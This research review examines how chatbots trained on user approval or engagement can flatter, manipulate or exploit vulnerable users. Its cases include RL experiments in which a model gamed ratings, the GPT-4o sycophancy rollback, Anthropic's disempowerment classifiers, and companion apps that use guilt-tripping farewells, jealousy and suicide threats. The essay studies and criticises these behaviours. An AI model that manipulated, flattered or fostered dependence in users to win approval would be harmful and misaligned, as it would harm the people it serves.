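Ordinary testing may not reveal the problem either. Williams and colleagues ran their trained chatbots through public tests of sycophancy and toxic language, and the chatbots often scored no worse than before training. The chatbot trained with 2 per cent vulnerable users scored the same as the original model. These tests consist of general questions with no sign that the user is vulnerable, so they would not trigger behaviour that the chatbot shows only to vulnerable people.

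The researchers also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always claimed that harmful advice was for the user's own good. In Pedro's case it also wrote, "I need to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy". This looks like a plan to exploit his dependence. But the researchers had pressed the chatbot in their instructions to keep searching for its motives, and a model's written reasons are not always what produced its answer.

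### Does a larger model behave better?

In the most direct follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens adapted three of the four settings, leaving out booking assistance, and trained eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Half of the simulated users were vulnerable. The researchers measured exploitation by how much worse each model treated vulnerable users than other users.

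Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in therapy talk (the correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84) but more in action advice (0.81) and political questions (0.72). To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues made action advice more like therapy talk in stages. Telling the chatbot that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between size and exploitation. The results came close to the therapy-talk pattern only after they also explicitly stated the user's vulnerability and removed differences in how the two groups of users wrote.

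Larger models therefore seem better at heeding an explicit warning that someone is vulnerable, but also better at noticing when someone merely sounds eager for validation and taking advantage of it. Real conversations do not usually include such a warning, so the results for action advice may be the better guide to everyday chatbots. All of these models are much smaller than today's leading models, and the pattern could change again at larger sizes.

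Safety training offered some protection here. Two models with about 7 billion parameters and no safety training exploited therapy users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while safety-trained models of the same size did so very little. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that extra safety examples barely helped, but the two teams trained their models differently. Eshuijs and colleagues had the model write five replies to each message and compared them with one another. If the model almost never wrote a harmful reply, the five would rarely include one for training to reward. Williams and colleagues picked the ten best conversations out of 160, so a rare but highly rated reply could still be selected.

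Selecting conversations with extreme ratings can also overrepresent a small group of users. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, about three conversations in a batch of 160 will involve them. If manipulation makes those three the highest-rated, they will be three of the ten examples the chatbot learns to imitate.

Eshuijs and colleagues did not retest the 2 per cent result. Each of their training runs used only 600 messages, so at that rate about twelve would have come from vulnerable users. They did confirm that standard safety tests are poor predictors of which models will become exploitative. Of the seven tests they examined, only a sycophancy test predicted this strongly, and only in action advice.

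The researchers also found that a chatbot can earn approval without harming the user. In therapy talk and action advice, replies that asked the user a question earned higher ratings, while refusals and suggestions to see a professional earned lower ones. A chatbot could therefore raise its score by showing more interest in the user. However, an AI model simulated these ratings, and a second model's ratings of the same replies agreed poorly with them. The results may partly reflect how the first model simulates users' preferences.

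*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) cites studies since 2024 in which flawed training examples or conversations with biased users made models more dishonest. It also cites remedies that penalise deception directly during training or have the model monitor itself.

### Companion chatbots trained to keep people talking

Companies were training models on user behaviour before these experiments. In 2023, Chai Research built a reward model that chose which of four possible replies its companion chatbot would send. The chatbot itself did not change, so it could only send replies that it might have written anyway.

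Irvine and colleagues had 50 million partial conversations to learn from. In a thirty-day trial with new users, they compared three reward models, each predicting a different behaviour. The table shows the change compared with using no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
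| The user will not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Avoiding replies that people wanted rewritten hardly lengthened conversations, but it raised retention twice as much as trying to keep people talking did. This is modest evidence that people come back for an innocent reason, which is that the chatbot annoys them less.

Star ratings were less useful. Users gave the maximum of four stars to 84 per cent of the replies they rated, so the low ratings carried most of the information. A reward model designed to target four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length, while models designed only to avoid the lowest ratings lengthened conversations by about 9 per cent.

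Irvine and colleagues report only practical side effects. Generating twice as many candidate replies doubles the computing required, and delaying each reply by a second shortens conversations by 3 per cent. They did not measure whether users were better or worse off.

In 2023 a widow blamed her husband's suicide on his conversations with a chatbot on Chai's app. Williams and colleagues thought the published messages resembled those of their own trained models and could have resulted from Chai's engagement training. This is a conjecture from screenshots, and testing it would require replies from the same chatbot with and without the reward model.

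### Training on hearts

Meta's experiment with Love reactions went further than Chai's because it changed the chatbot itself. Han and colleagues trained their predictor on a million examples, a tenth of which had received a heart. They then made three versions of the chatbot, which differed only in how heavily predicted hearts counted in training, and tested each on at least a million messages from real users.

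The version with a moderate weight received 9.7 per cent more hearts than the version with no weight, though the margin of error ran from about 1 to 19 per cent. Hearts are so rare that even the 28 per cent rise in the version with the heaviest weight amounts to about 28 extra hearts in every 100,000 replies, so the reactions of a very small minority were shaping the chatbot for everyone.

As the weight on hearts increased, the chatbot became more cheerful but scored lower on helpfulness, by 4 per cent in the moderate version and 16 per cent in the heaviest. Both versions also scored lower on safety. The predictor tended to give low scores to justified refusals, because people seldom give a heart to a chatbot that has refused their request. It also seemed poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones.

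The word "bye" also became more common, appearing in 0.7 per cent of the original chatbot's replies, 2 per cent of the moderate version's and 2.8 per cent of the heaviest version's. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. A lonely user might have found these versions warmer but less likely to keep the conversation going.

Training on approval does not always push a chatbot towards prolonging conversations. Chai rewarded replies that kept conversations going, while Meta rewarded a reaction that people tend to leave at the end of a conversation, and each chatbot shifted towards the behaviour that earned its reward.

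Han and colleagues broke down their results by type of conversation but not by type of user, so a chatbot that had learned to treat a few vulnerable people differently could have produced the same figures.

Meta was more cautious about user reactions in its later work on AI characters. Nie and colleagues built models to predict whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation, but decided that neither prediction was safe to use as a direct training target. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even if it led to a better answer later. They also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when pleasantries and flattery are common, so the thumbs-up model scored flattery highly. Nie and colleagues compared this to the sycophancy that forced OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update.

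The company used these predictions only to help choose example replies, and relied mainly on paid annotators' choices. The annotators were still judging which reply was more engaging, so the company was still trying to maximise engagement. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased use of the product. The largest increases were 8.8 per cent in how often people used it and 19.4 per cent in how much they used it.

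### Easily swayed is not the same as attached

The simulated users in these experiments do not depend on the chatbot. They have no history with it, would lose nothing if it disappeared and have no reason to fear it. Williams and colleagues used the word "overdependent" in their instructions to Claude, but the dependence is only a line in a profile. In practice, the "vulnerable" users are easily swayed or want to hear that a bad idea is a good one.

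The researchers also decided in advance that such users would reward harmful advice, so the experiments show how misleading approval affects a model in training, but not how common it is. Williams and colleagues reply that their conclusion holds even if only a small minority of users are like this. That defence is reasonable, provided that a chatbot can identify those users.

Attachment would probably affect training differently from being easily swayed. Easily swayed users approve more of bad treatment than of good, so training on their approval pushes the chatbot toward bad treatment. The dependent users in the earlier invented example still approved slightly more of good treatment, so their ratings would weakly favor it in training.

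The greater danger may be that training rewards a chatbot for making people dependent in the first place. In that example, dependent users who were treated badly approved more often than free users who were treated well, so a chatbot could score higher by making a user dependent and neglecting them than by serving a free user well.

Williams and colleagues could not have observed this, because their conversations lasted only one or two exchanges and each user's vulnerability was fixed from the start. When they tried training on conversations of up to ten exchanges, the training became unstable, and the chatbots were not much more harmful than those trained on shorter conversations. A better training method might give a different result, and even ten exchanges is very short compared with a relationship that lasts for months.

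A proper test would need simulated users who become attached over many sessions, and a chatbot that learns from their ratings while this happens. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of how far chatbots encourage one-sided relationships, already uses simulated users who grow more attached during a conversation. They begin by expressing appreciation and end by treating the chatbot as one of the most important relationships in their lives. *CoMPASS* measures how existing chatbots respond, but does not train them on these users' approval.

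In *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom*, Tamai and Dan (2026) simulated students who repeatedly consult a chatbot. After each exchange, an AI model updated the student's scores for stress, happiness, self-reliance, sociability and dependence on AI. Tamai and Dan warn that these scores do not measure effects on people, and they found that the label describing a student's type affected the model's scoring. If a developer trained a chatbot on scores like these, the chatbot might learn to improve the scores with little effect on anyone's real dependence.

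Researchers have also begun training models on simulated engagement. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) acknowledges that developers could use simulated rewards to make products addictive, and says its own method aims for long-term satisfaction and "constructive engagement".

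## User ratings of deployed assistants

Once a chatbot is on the market, people with real problems and attachments rate it. We can learn more from their ratings than from those of simulated users, but the real users' ratings are harder to interpret because nobody has decided in advance whom the chatbot will treat badly. Researchers have to judge that from the conversations or from what happens afterwards.

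### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and four days later began withdrawing it. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI explained that May that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), gives a simpler explanation, that OpenAI had put too much weight on exchanges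 that users liked. Neither account compares the update with a version trained without the ratings, so the size of the ratings' effect is unknown.

Before release, OpenAI ran its usual trial of the new version on a small share of users, known as an *A/B test*. People preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees who spoke to the newspaper. If flattery raises both preference and daily use, checking one against the other is little use.

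Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company weighed these impressions against good test scores and favourable user data. It relied on the scores and user data, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

Complaints began almost at once. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

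### Who complained and who didn't

It is unclear why the public disliked what the A/B testers had liked. People may enjoy a compliment at first but tire of it when it is repeated. Once everyone had the update, users could also compare responses and find that the chatbot was calling all of them geniuses. Or perhaps most users still liked it, since the complaints came from what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call OpenAI's most vocal users. Neither OpenAI nor the newspaper reports whether the average rating fell after the release.

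On any of these explanations, the correction came from people who noticed the flattery and lost nothing by objecting to it, which is how feedback from users who are free to object is supposed to work. OpenAI did not report dependent users' ratings separately, so the episode shows that approval can mislead a company about its users in general, but not whether dependent users' approval misleads it more.

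Since March, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders had been receiving a wave of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The emails were full of praise, but they were also one of the first signs that something was wrong. OpenAI could recognise this because somebody read them, whereas a count of thumbs-ups would have recorded the same enthusiasm as approval of the model.

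OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced. But Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version was one of them. After the outcry, OpenAI had withdrawn a version that was flattering enough to be funny and replaced it with one whose flattery was less conspicuous. Over that spring and summer, some people talked to ChatGPT for many hours a day. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with it, and three of those people died. These cases don't show that training on ratings caused anyone's crisis, but retention figures would not have distinguished a person who came back every day during a breakdown from a satisfied customer.

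OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, and to block releases based on its testers' judgement even when A/B tests look good. Both remedies use evidence other than user approval. OpenAI also said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help with flattery people tire of and advice they come to regret. It would help much less with users who grow more attached to the chatbot every month, because their long-term satisfaction might be the highest of all.

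### Classifying 1.5 million conversations

An A/B test compares whole versions of a model and doesn't identify the conversations that went wrong. In a January 2026 study, Sharma and colleagues looked for such conversations directly in a sample of 1.5 million that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model filtered out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the remaining 110,000 on seven scales from "none" to "severe".

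The study's central idea is *situational disempowerment*, the extent to which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone values, so the team mostly measured the *potential* for each kind of disempowerment. They also measured four *amplifying factors*, which are not harmful in themselves but might make disempowerment more likely. The table gives the rates of severe cases from Anthropic's summary of the study.

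| What the team measured | What it means | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | The chatbot could lead the user to false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) |
| Value judgement distortion potential | The user hands moral judgements to the chatbot, such as whether they are a good person | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | The user hands over decisions that involve their values, such as what to write to a partner | 1 in 6,000 |
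| Authority projection (amplifying factor) | The user treats the chatbot as a superior, in extreme cases as a master or a god | 1 in 3,900 |
| Attachment (amplifying factor) | The user has a strong emotional bond with the chatbot | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency (amplifying factor) | The user needs the chatbot to get through daily life | 1 in 2,500 |
| Vulnerability (amplifying factor) | The user is in crisis or under severe strain | 1 in 300 |

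In the worst cases of reality distortion, users described being watched or persecuted, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In cases of action distortion, Claude often wrote complete messages for users to send to a romantic interest, sometimes with advice on how many hours to wait before sending them. Users had usually asked for this, with questions such as "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?", and they seldom argued with the answer.

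Two of the amplifying factors, attachment and reliance, are close to what this report calls dependence. Attached users most often treated Claude as a therapist or a romantic partner. In one group, whose members described Claude as their only emotional outlet, about half said the habit was a problem but continued it. Anyone judging by their return visits alone would have thought they viewed it more favorably than they said they did. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance involved someone whose other sources of support had collapsed.

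All four factors were associated with higher disempowerment potential and with more signs that this potential had turned into actual distortion. Authority projection and attachment were most strongly associated with those signs.

The grades are approximate. On 50 conversations that a person also graded, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the same level 74 per cent of the time and was within one level 96 per cent of the time.

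### Approval falls when the user notices

Claude's users can give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which shares the conversation with Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues applied the same classifiers to 563,612 rated conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Overall, 79.8 per cent of the ratings were thumbs-up. The share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, for each of the three kinds.

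The team then picked out conversations with signs that the distortion had actually happened. Some users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and told Claude "you've opened my eyes", and some acted on these beliefs by ending relationships or confronting the supposed conspirators. Approval in these conversations was still above average. Other users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then wrote things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Approval was well below average in these conversations and in those where a user appeared to have made value judgements that were not their own.

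If the classifiers are right, Claude served all of these people badly, but only some of them had found out. Someone who sends the wrong message to an ex may realise the mistake by the evening, but a user whom the chatbot helped convince that the neighbours are spying on them may never learn otherwise, and meanwhile has every reason to be grateful to it. Ratings can therefore be quite good for detecting mistakes with quick, visible consequences, but miss those that change what the user believes.

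Some of this contrast comes from how the team found its cases. The signs of distorted action included expressions of regret, and someone who has just told a chatbot "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The signs of an adopted belief included gratitude, such as "thank you for saving the day Claude". We can't use the comparison to estimate how often people who follow a chatbot's advice later turn against it, because the team didn't count people as regretful if they kept their regret to themselves. There is stronger evidence that people can adopt a false belief, act on it to their detriment and still approve of the conversation that encouraged it.

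The result for value judgements is the least reliable because the team found no clear examples to check that classifier against, and the classifier detected no cases in the main sample of 1.5 million.

### How much was a thumbs-up worth?

These figures put rough bounds on the likelihood ratio of a thumbs-up, if we count a conversation without moderate or severe potential as good treatment. The flagged conversations had above-average approval, so the ratio is below 1, but it can't be far below because they made up less than a tenth of the sample. Even if they had been a full tenth and all had received a thumbs-up, approval of the rest would have been about 78 per cent, for a ratio of 0.78. An observer who started with even odds would then put the chance of good treatment at 44 per cent after seeing a thumbs-up, so for this kind of harm a thumbs-up is at most weak evidence of bad treatment.

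Conversations flagged for this kind of harm received fewer thumbs-down ratings than average. Most complaints are probably about something else, such as a wrong answer or code that doesn't run. A company could therefore fix everything its users complained about and still leave the distorting conversations untouched, even though OpenAI is surely right that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

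Timing also complicates the comparison between flagged conversations and the overall average. The share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 75.7 per cent in October 2024 to 83.7 per cent a year later, and disempowerment potential became more common over the same period, especially after May 2025. Flagged conversations therefore come disproportionately from months when approval was higher overall. Conversations picked at random from July to October 2025 would have had an approval rate about three percentage points above the overall average. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, which is reassuring, but they report no comparison of conversations from the same month.

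Claude's user ratings rose steadily that year, and Claude may well have been improving. As models make fewer outright mistakes, people have less to complain about, and personal conversations become a larger share of what they rate. That would raise both approval and measured disempowerment potential, even if Claude treated nobody worse than before. The researchers considered this explanation along with several others, including a change in who gives ratings, and could not separate them.

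The study also used a measure somewhat closer to return visits, which was whether subjects became more popular in the months when their conversations had more disempowerment potential. The correlation was 0.92 for mental health and psychology and −0.92 for software development. These figures add very little evidence, because with only about 14 months of data, any two things that both rose over the period would correlate highly.

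The largest gap in the ratings data is that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Someone who asks Claude whether her boyfriend is manipulative might give a thumbs-up to a confident verdict, but she might have been just as likely to give one to a reply that helped her think it through. People who confide in a chatbot may also be more generous raters than people who argue with it. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user may have been approving of the useful parts, which may have been most of it, and not the rest. Ratings also come only from users who choose to give them, and they may do so mostly when a conversation was unusually good or bad.

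### Does the preference model share the users' taste?

User ratings matter most if they shape the next model. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model of the kind used in training would reward disempowering answers. Their procedure had four steps:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations, each ending with a message that invited a disempowering answer, such as a plea to be told what to do.
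2. A smaller model, under instructions to validate users and give them firm directions, answered each one ten times. The team kept the 360 conversations that most reliably drew disempowering answers.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each of the 360 up to 32 times, without those instructions, and Opus marked which answers supported disempowerment.
4. The preference model scored the answers, and the team kept the highest-scoring one.

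The last step is called *best-of-N sampling*, where N is the number of answers to choose from. A larger N selects more strongly for answers the preference model scores highly. As N rose, the share of disempowering answers among those selected would grow if the model tended to score them above other answers, and shrink if it tended to score them below.

The share of disempowering answers hardly changed when the team selected for high scores from the preference model. This model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it did not favour disempowering ones in the way the raw thumbs data might suggest. But selecting for its scores did not reduce them either, so a chatbot that began by giving disempowering answers to these prompts would have continued to do so, however strong the selection.

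One published example raises a question about what the test measures. At one in the afternoon, a user with a report due has not eaten, is too tired to think, and asks Claude to "just decide for me". One answer, which the researchers count as the disempowering one, tells the user to stop and eat something immediately. The other gives much the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. The preference model scored the first answer 0.838 and the second −0.139, so by the formula given earlier, the first would be preferred about 73 per cent of the time.

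I̶t is hard to see who was harmed.

The user asked for a decision about lunch and got a sensible one. Sharma and colleagues allow for such cases. They compare disempowerment potential to a doctor's power over a patient, which good doctors use well, and suggest that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". They also found that their grader sometimes marked near-identical advice differently because one version added a phrase like "but you know best".

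The same doubt applies to the user ratings, because the comparison combines moderate and severe cases. Confirming someone's belief that their family is plotting against them is bad treatment on almost any view, but drafting a text message for a nervous person often isn't. Some of the above-average approval may therefore have come from people whom Claude had helped.

### Attached users' ratings

The main analysis does not break approval down by users' attachment to Claude or reliance on it, and the appendices report only how common each factor was among rated conversations over time. Vulnerability grew the most, with moderate cases reaching about 4 per cent of rated conversations by November 2025, while attachment and reliance grew more slowly.

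If dependence makes approval weaker evidence of alignment, attached users should give a thumbs-up at similar rates whether or not a conversation went badly, while other users' rates should differ more. The team had already graded the rated conversations for attachment and reliance, so it could make this comparison without collecting new data.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being*, Phang, Chan and colleagues (2025) searched more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations in OpenAI's logs for emotional cues. They also surveyed over 4,000 users and compared how they felt about ChatGPT with features of their conversations. The heaviest users' conversations had more emotional content, and some included pet names. Emotional content is a sign of attachment, but it doesn't measure how well the chatbot treated anyone, so it cannot show whether attached users were right to think well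 of it.

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with a less validating model, and some users felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI later estimated that 0.15 per cent of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment. That is about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users, too few to change the average rating much.

Log studies published in 2026 have focused on what chatbots say. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5 per cent of their messages, and sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's beliefs. It examined conversations that had gone badly wrong, so the figure is not an estimate for ordinary use. A broader Anthropic study quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), found sycophancy in 9 per cent of conversations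 seeking personal guidance, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. A user whom Claude has wrongly assured of a spiritual calling may go on giving it a thumbs-up for years, because that error is probably harder to discover than bad advice about a spreadsheet.

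## Companion apps: chat audits, farewell experiments and diaries

The makers of companion apps sell the relationship itself, so they have more to lose than the makers of general assistants when a user says goodbye. Researchers can study these farewells to see how an app responds to someone who wants to leave. They have also interviewed people who regard a chatbot as their partner, and read chats that users donated or posted online.

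### What the apps reply to a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched three sets of conversations for 60 common farewells. At least one appeared in 23 per cent of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12 per cent of each of the other two sets, which came from a wellbeing app called Flourish and a chatbot used in an earlier experiment. Longer conversations were more likely to contain a goodbye, and more than 50 per cent of very long ones did.

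They then audited six popular apps. An AI model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers repeated this 200 times per app and judged whether the companion's reply used emotional pressure to keep the user from leaving. This happened in 59 per cent of conversations on PolyBuzz, 57 on Talkie, 31 on Replika, 26.5 on Character.ai, 13.5 on Chai and none on Flourish. The headline average of 37 per cent excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31. Every conversation was new and short, so the apps may treat long-term users differently.

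To test whether the pressure works, the team had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion named Jessie and then send a scripted goodbye. Jessie gave a randomly chosen reply, and participants could then leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

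| Type of reply | Wording | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average stay after the reply | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A plain farewell | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hook | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
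| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Neediness | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |

A sixth tactic, carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye, made up 3 per cent of the manipulative replies, and the team did not test it. (The shares add up to more than 100 because some replies used two tactics.)

### Longer sessions, no more enjoyment

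All five tactics kept people longer than a plain farewell did. To find out why, De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how curious, angry or guilty they had felt when they read the reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. The researchers then tested whether each reply changed each of these feelings, and whether people with more of that feeling stayed longer or wrote more.

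Curiosity accounted for part of the hook's effect. Angrier participants sent more messages and wrote more words but didn't stay longer, which fits people typing a quick retort and leaving. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the increase. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued, and people repeated that they wanted to leave in three-quarters of them. Many were just being polite. After Jessie pleaded that it was afraid of being left alone, one participant reassured it that it had been "more than enough".

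Another experiment, with 1,160 people, compared only the hook and the plain farewell. After a 15-minute chat, the hook raised curiosity from 52 to 68 points out of 100 but left expected enjoyment almost unchanged (57 with the hook, 58 without). People still stayed longer with the hook, so a product team that used session length to measure satisfaction would have recorded it as an improvement. If we count a manipulative reply as worse treatment than a polite one, a long stay after a goodbye is evidence of bad treatment, with a likelihood ratio below 1 for good treatment.

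The hook added only about 82 seconds to a 15-minute chat, and wanting to hear the end of someone's sentence is weak evidence of dependence. The claim that participants stayed because of their feelings is also less certain than the measured times, because the experiment did not randomly assign feelings and participants reported them after the extra conversation. The team did not measure whether anyone came back the next day.

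If I ran one of these companies, the ratings of intention to quit would worry me more than the timings alone.

Restraint and neediness made people much more inclined to quit. The hook kept people longest and did not increase their intention to quit, although participants rated it as more manipulative than a plain farewell. Complaints and cancellations would therefore probably remove the two cruder tactics and leave the most effective one in place.

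Some participants in the Jessie experiment later discussed it on Reddit. One wrote that the chatbot resembled an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide if they left her. These participants had chatted with Jessie for only 15 minutes and risked nothing by criticizing it.

### Sixteen relationships

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people with much more at stake, who had each been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot when they were about 18 to 25. Thirteen of them also shared excerpts from their chats. Some used companion apps, while others had relationships with ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. Ten of the relationships were ongoing.

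The chatbots often pushed the relationship forward. One added a note to an essay thanking its "human partner", and when the woman using it asked what that meant, it asked whether she would be willing to be one. Another more or less proposed marriage at an imaginary playground. In a scene that a man had set up with separate bedrooms, his companion climbed into his bed.

Several companions also claimed to need looking after. One woman said good morning and "I love you" to hers each day, and it repeatedly asked whether she meant it. When a student wrote that he was tired of studying, his companion replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He stopped discussing his own complaint and asked what was worrying it.

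The belittling of friends and family was mostly mild. When one woman's parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion suggested they might not understand how much it meant to her, and promised to stand by her even if others didn't. Another woman's companion acted openly jealous, sending notifications while she was visiting her boyfriend to ask where she was and why she was with someone else. She started calling her boyfriend her "boy best friend" to appease it, and it responded a little better. Anyone reading only that message would have misjudged her relationships with both her boyfriend and the companion.

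The worst case involved a character that another user had based on a mentally ill character in a book the woman didn't know. It called her an idiot and told her to change her dress before a party. When she tried to break up with it, it threatened to kill itself. She was badly frightened and is now afraid to try another AI relationship.

In the interviews, users made complaints that their return visits alone would not have revealed. One woman objected to her companion's constant sexual remarks and accusations of infidelity, but had kept up the relationship for more than a year. Another woman thought her companion probably loved her, even though it would block her after an argument, and winning it back used up her free messages until she had to pay for more.

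Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design these companions to retain users. Interviews with users cannot establish that, because users see what a chatbot writes but not why. Some participants had posted publicly about their relationships, and all chose which excerpts to share, so the study shows that such exchanges occur but not how often.

### How common is it?

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, and found behaviour related to emotional overreliance in 63 per cent. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the most common such behaviour was treating the AI as a genuine companion, which is the apps' intended use. Signs of emotional dependence appeared in 16 conversations. In five, users said they had no need to talk to other people.

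The team found observable harm in 12 conversations, or 10.5 per cent. Their list of harms includes dependency and attachment, so some of the overlap they report between overreliance and harm is true by definition. They do not claim that one caused the other, and they warn against treating close relationships with AI as a disorder. They excluded 41 transcripts that consisted only of role-play, where jealous or threatening characters seem most likely to appear.

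Users may bring out some of the bad behaviour. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 30,000 chat excerpts that people had posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. The emotions the chatbots expressed tended to follow the users', most closely for joy and love. An AI classifier found that when users wrote something sexual or violent, the chatbots played along in roughly 60 to 70 per cent of cases, but the classifier agreed with human judges only 61 per cent of the time.

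Chu and colleagues say that users overwhelmingly start the harmful exchanges, but their counts are less one-sided. In the first turn of an excerpt, more users than chatbots produced their first sexual, violent or harassing message, but in each of the next three turns, more chatbots did. An excerpt may also begin long after the conversation did, so its first turn may not show who started the harmful exchange. People post the chats they find funny or shocking, so none of these rates applies to ordinary use.

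### Point by point against coercive control

None of these researchers measured coercive control, although Chen and Hiniker compare some of their findings to abusive relationships. The resemblance is much closer on some points than on others.

Appeals to sympathy are the closest match between the jail calls and the companion apps. When women in the recorded jail calls changed their minds, it was usually because of such appeals, and about 8 per cent of the farewell replies from the five commercial apps implied that the companion would suffer if the user left. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that these messages make leaving harder in two ways, because the user loses a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone in need. The Jessie experiment gives this little support, since neediness was the least effective tactic and guilt explained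 none of the tactics' effects. But its participants had only just met Jessie, and De Freitas predicts a stronger effect among attached users. Testing that prediction would need a separate experiment.

Isolation is a weaker match, because a chatbot can only talk, whereas an abuser can forbid visits or take away a phone. Some companions did disparage a user's boyfriend or present themselves as the only one who understood. But one in the donated chats encouraged a user to seek human support, and an interviewee's companion told her that it might be good for her to go out and meet people, though it added that she would always have the companion.

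Alternating warmth and withdrawal is rarer still. The companion that blocked its user after arguments is a clear example, and one woman in the donated chats complained that her companion no longer sent poems and flowers. But most companions seem to be warm nearly all the time. If they create strong attachments, they probably do so mainly through constant affection rather than the process Dutton and Painter described.

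There is little evidence of monitoring. The "where are you?" notifications resemble messages from a controlling partner, but there is no sign that the app had the woman's location or could have acted on it. The company holds a record of what she typed, which is a privacy risk, but that differs from a husband checking her phone and punishing her for what he finds.

Threats do occur. About 5 per cent of the farewell replies from the five apps used the language of physical restraint, and one of the 16 interviewees received a suicide threat. A person who threatens suicide may carry it out, and someone who grabs another person's arm can hurt them, but an app user can close the window.

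### Where the comparison fails

The largest difference is that a chatbot cannot hit anyone or take the rent money, so users have no reason to praise it out of fear of these harms.

Deleting an app is also easy in practical terms. Six of the 16 interviewees had ended their relationships. But Bhat (2025) surveyed 344 Character.AI users for *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality*, and some found it hard to leave. One said they had deleted the app three times and kept reinstalling it. Another felt guilty, as if leaving meant abandoning someone. Character.AI warned users on its deletion screen that they would lose "the love that we shared". Bhat classed 77 per cent of respondents as having trouble controlling their use, but recruited partly from a forum for people trying to quit, so the figure is weak evidence about users in general.

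Many users also run the relationship themselves, with far more power than victims of coercive control have. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied people with companions on general chatbots such as ChatGPT, using Reddit posts, a survey of 43 people and 13 interviews. The survey respondents thought they had more influence over the relationship than the companion or the company. Some wrote detailed instructions for the companion's behavior, kept files of shared memories, and moved the companion to another company's model when an update spoiled it.

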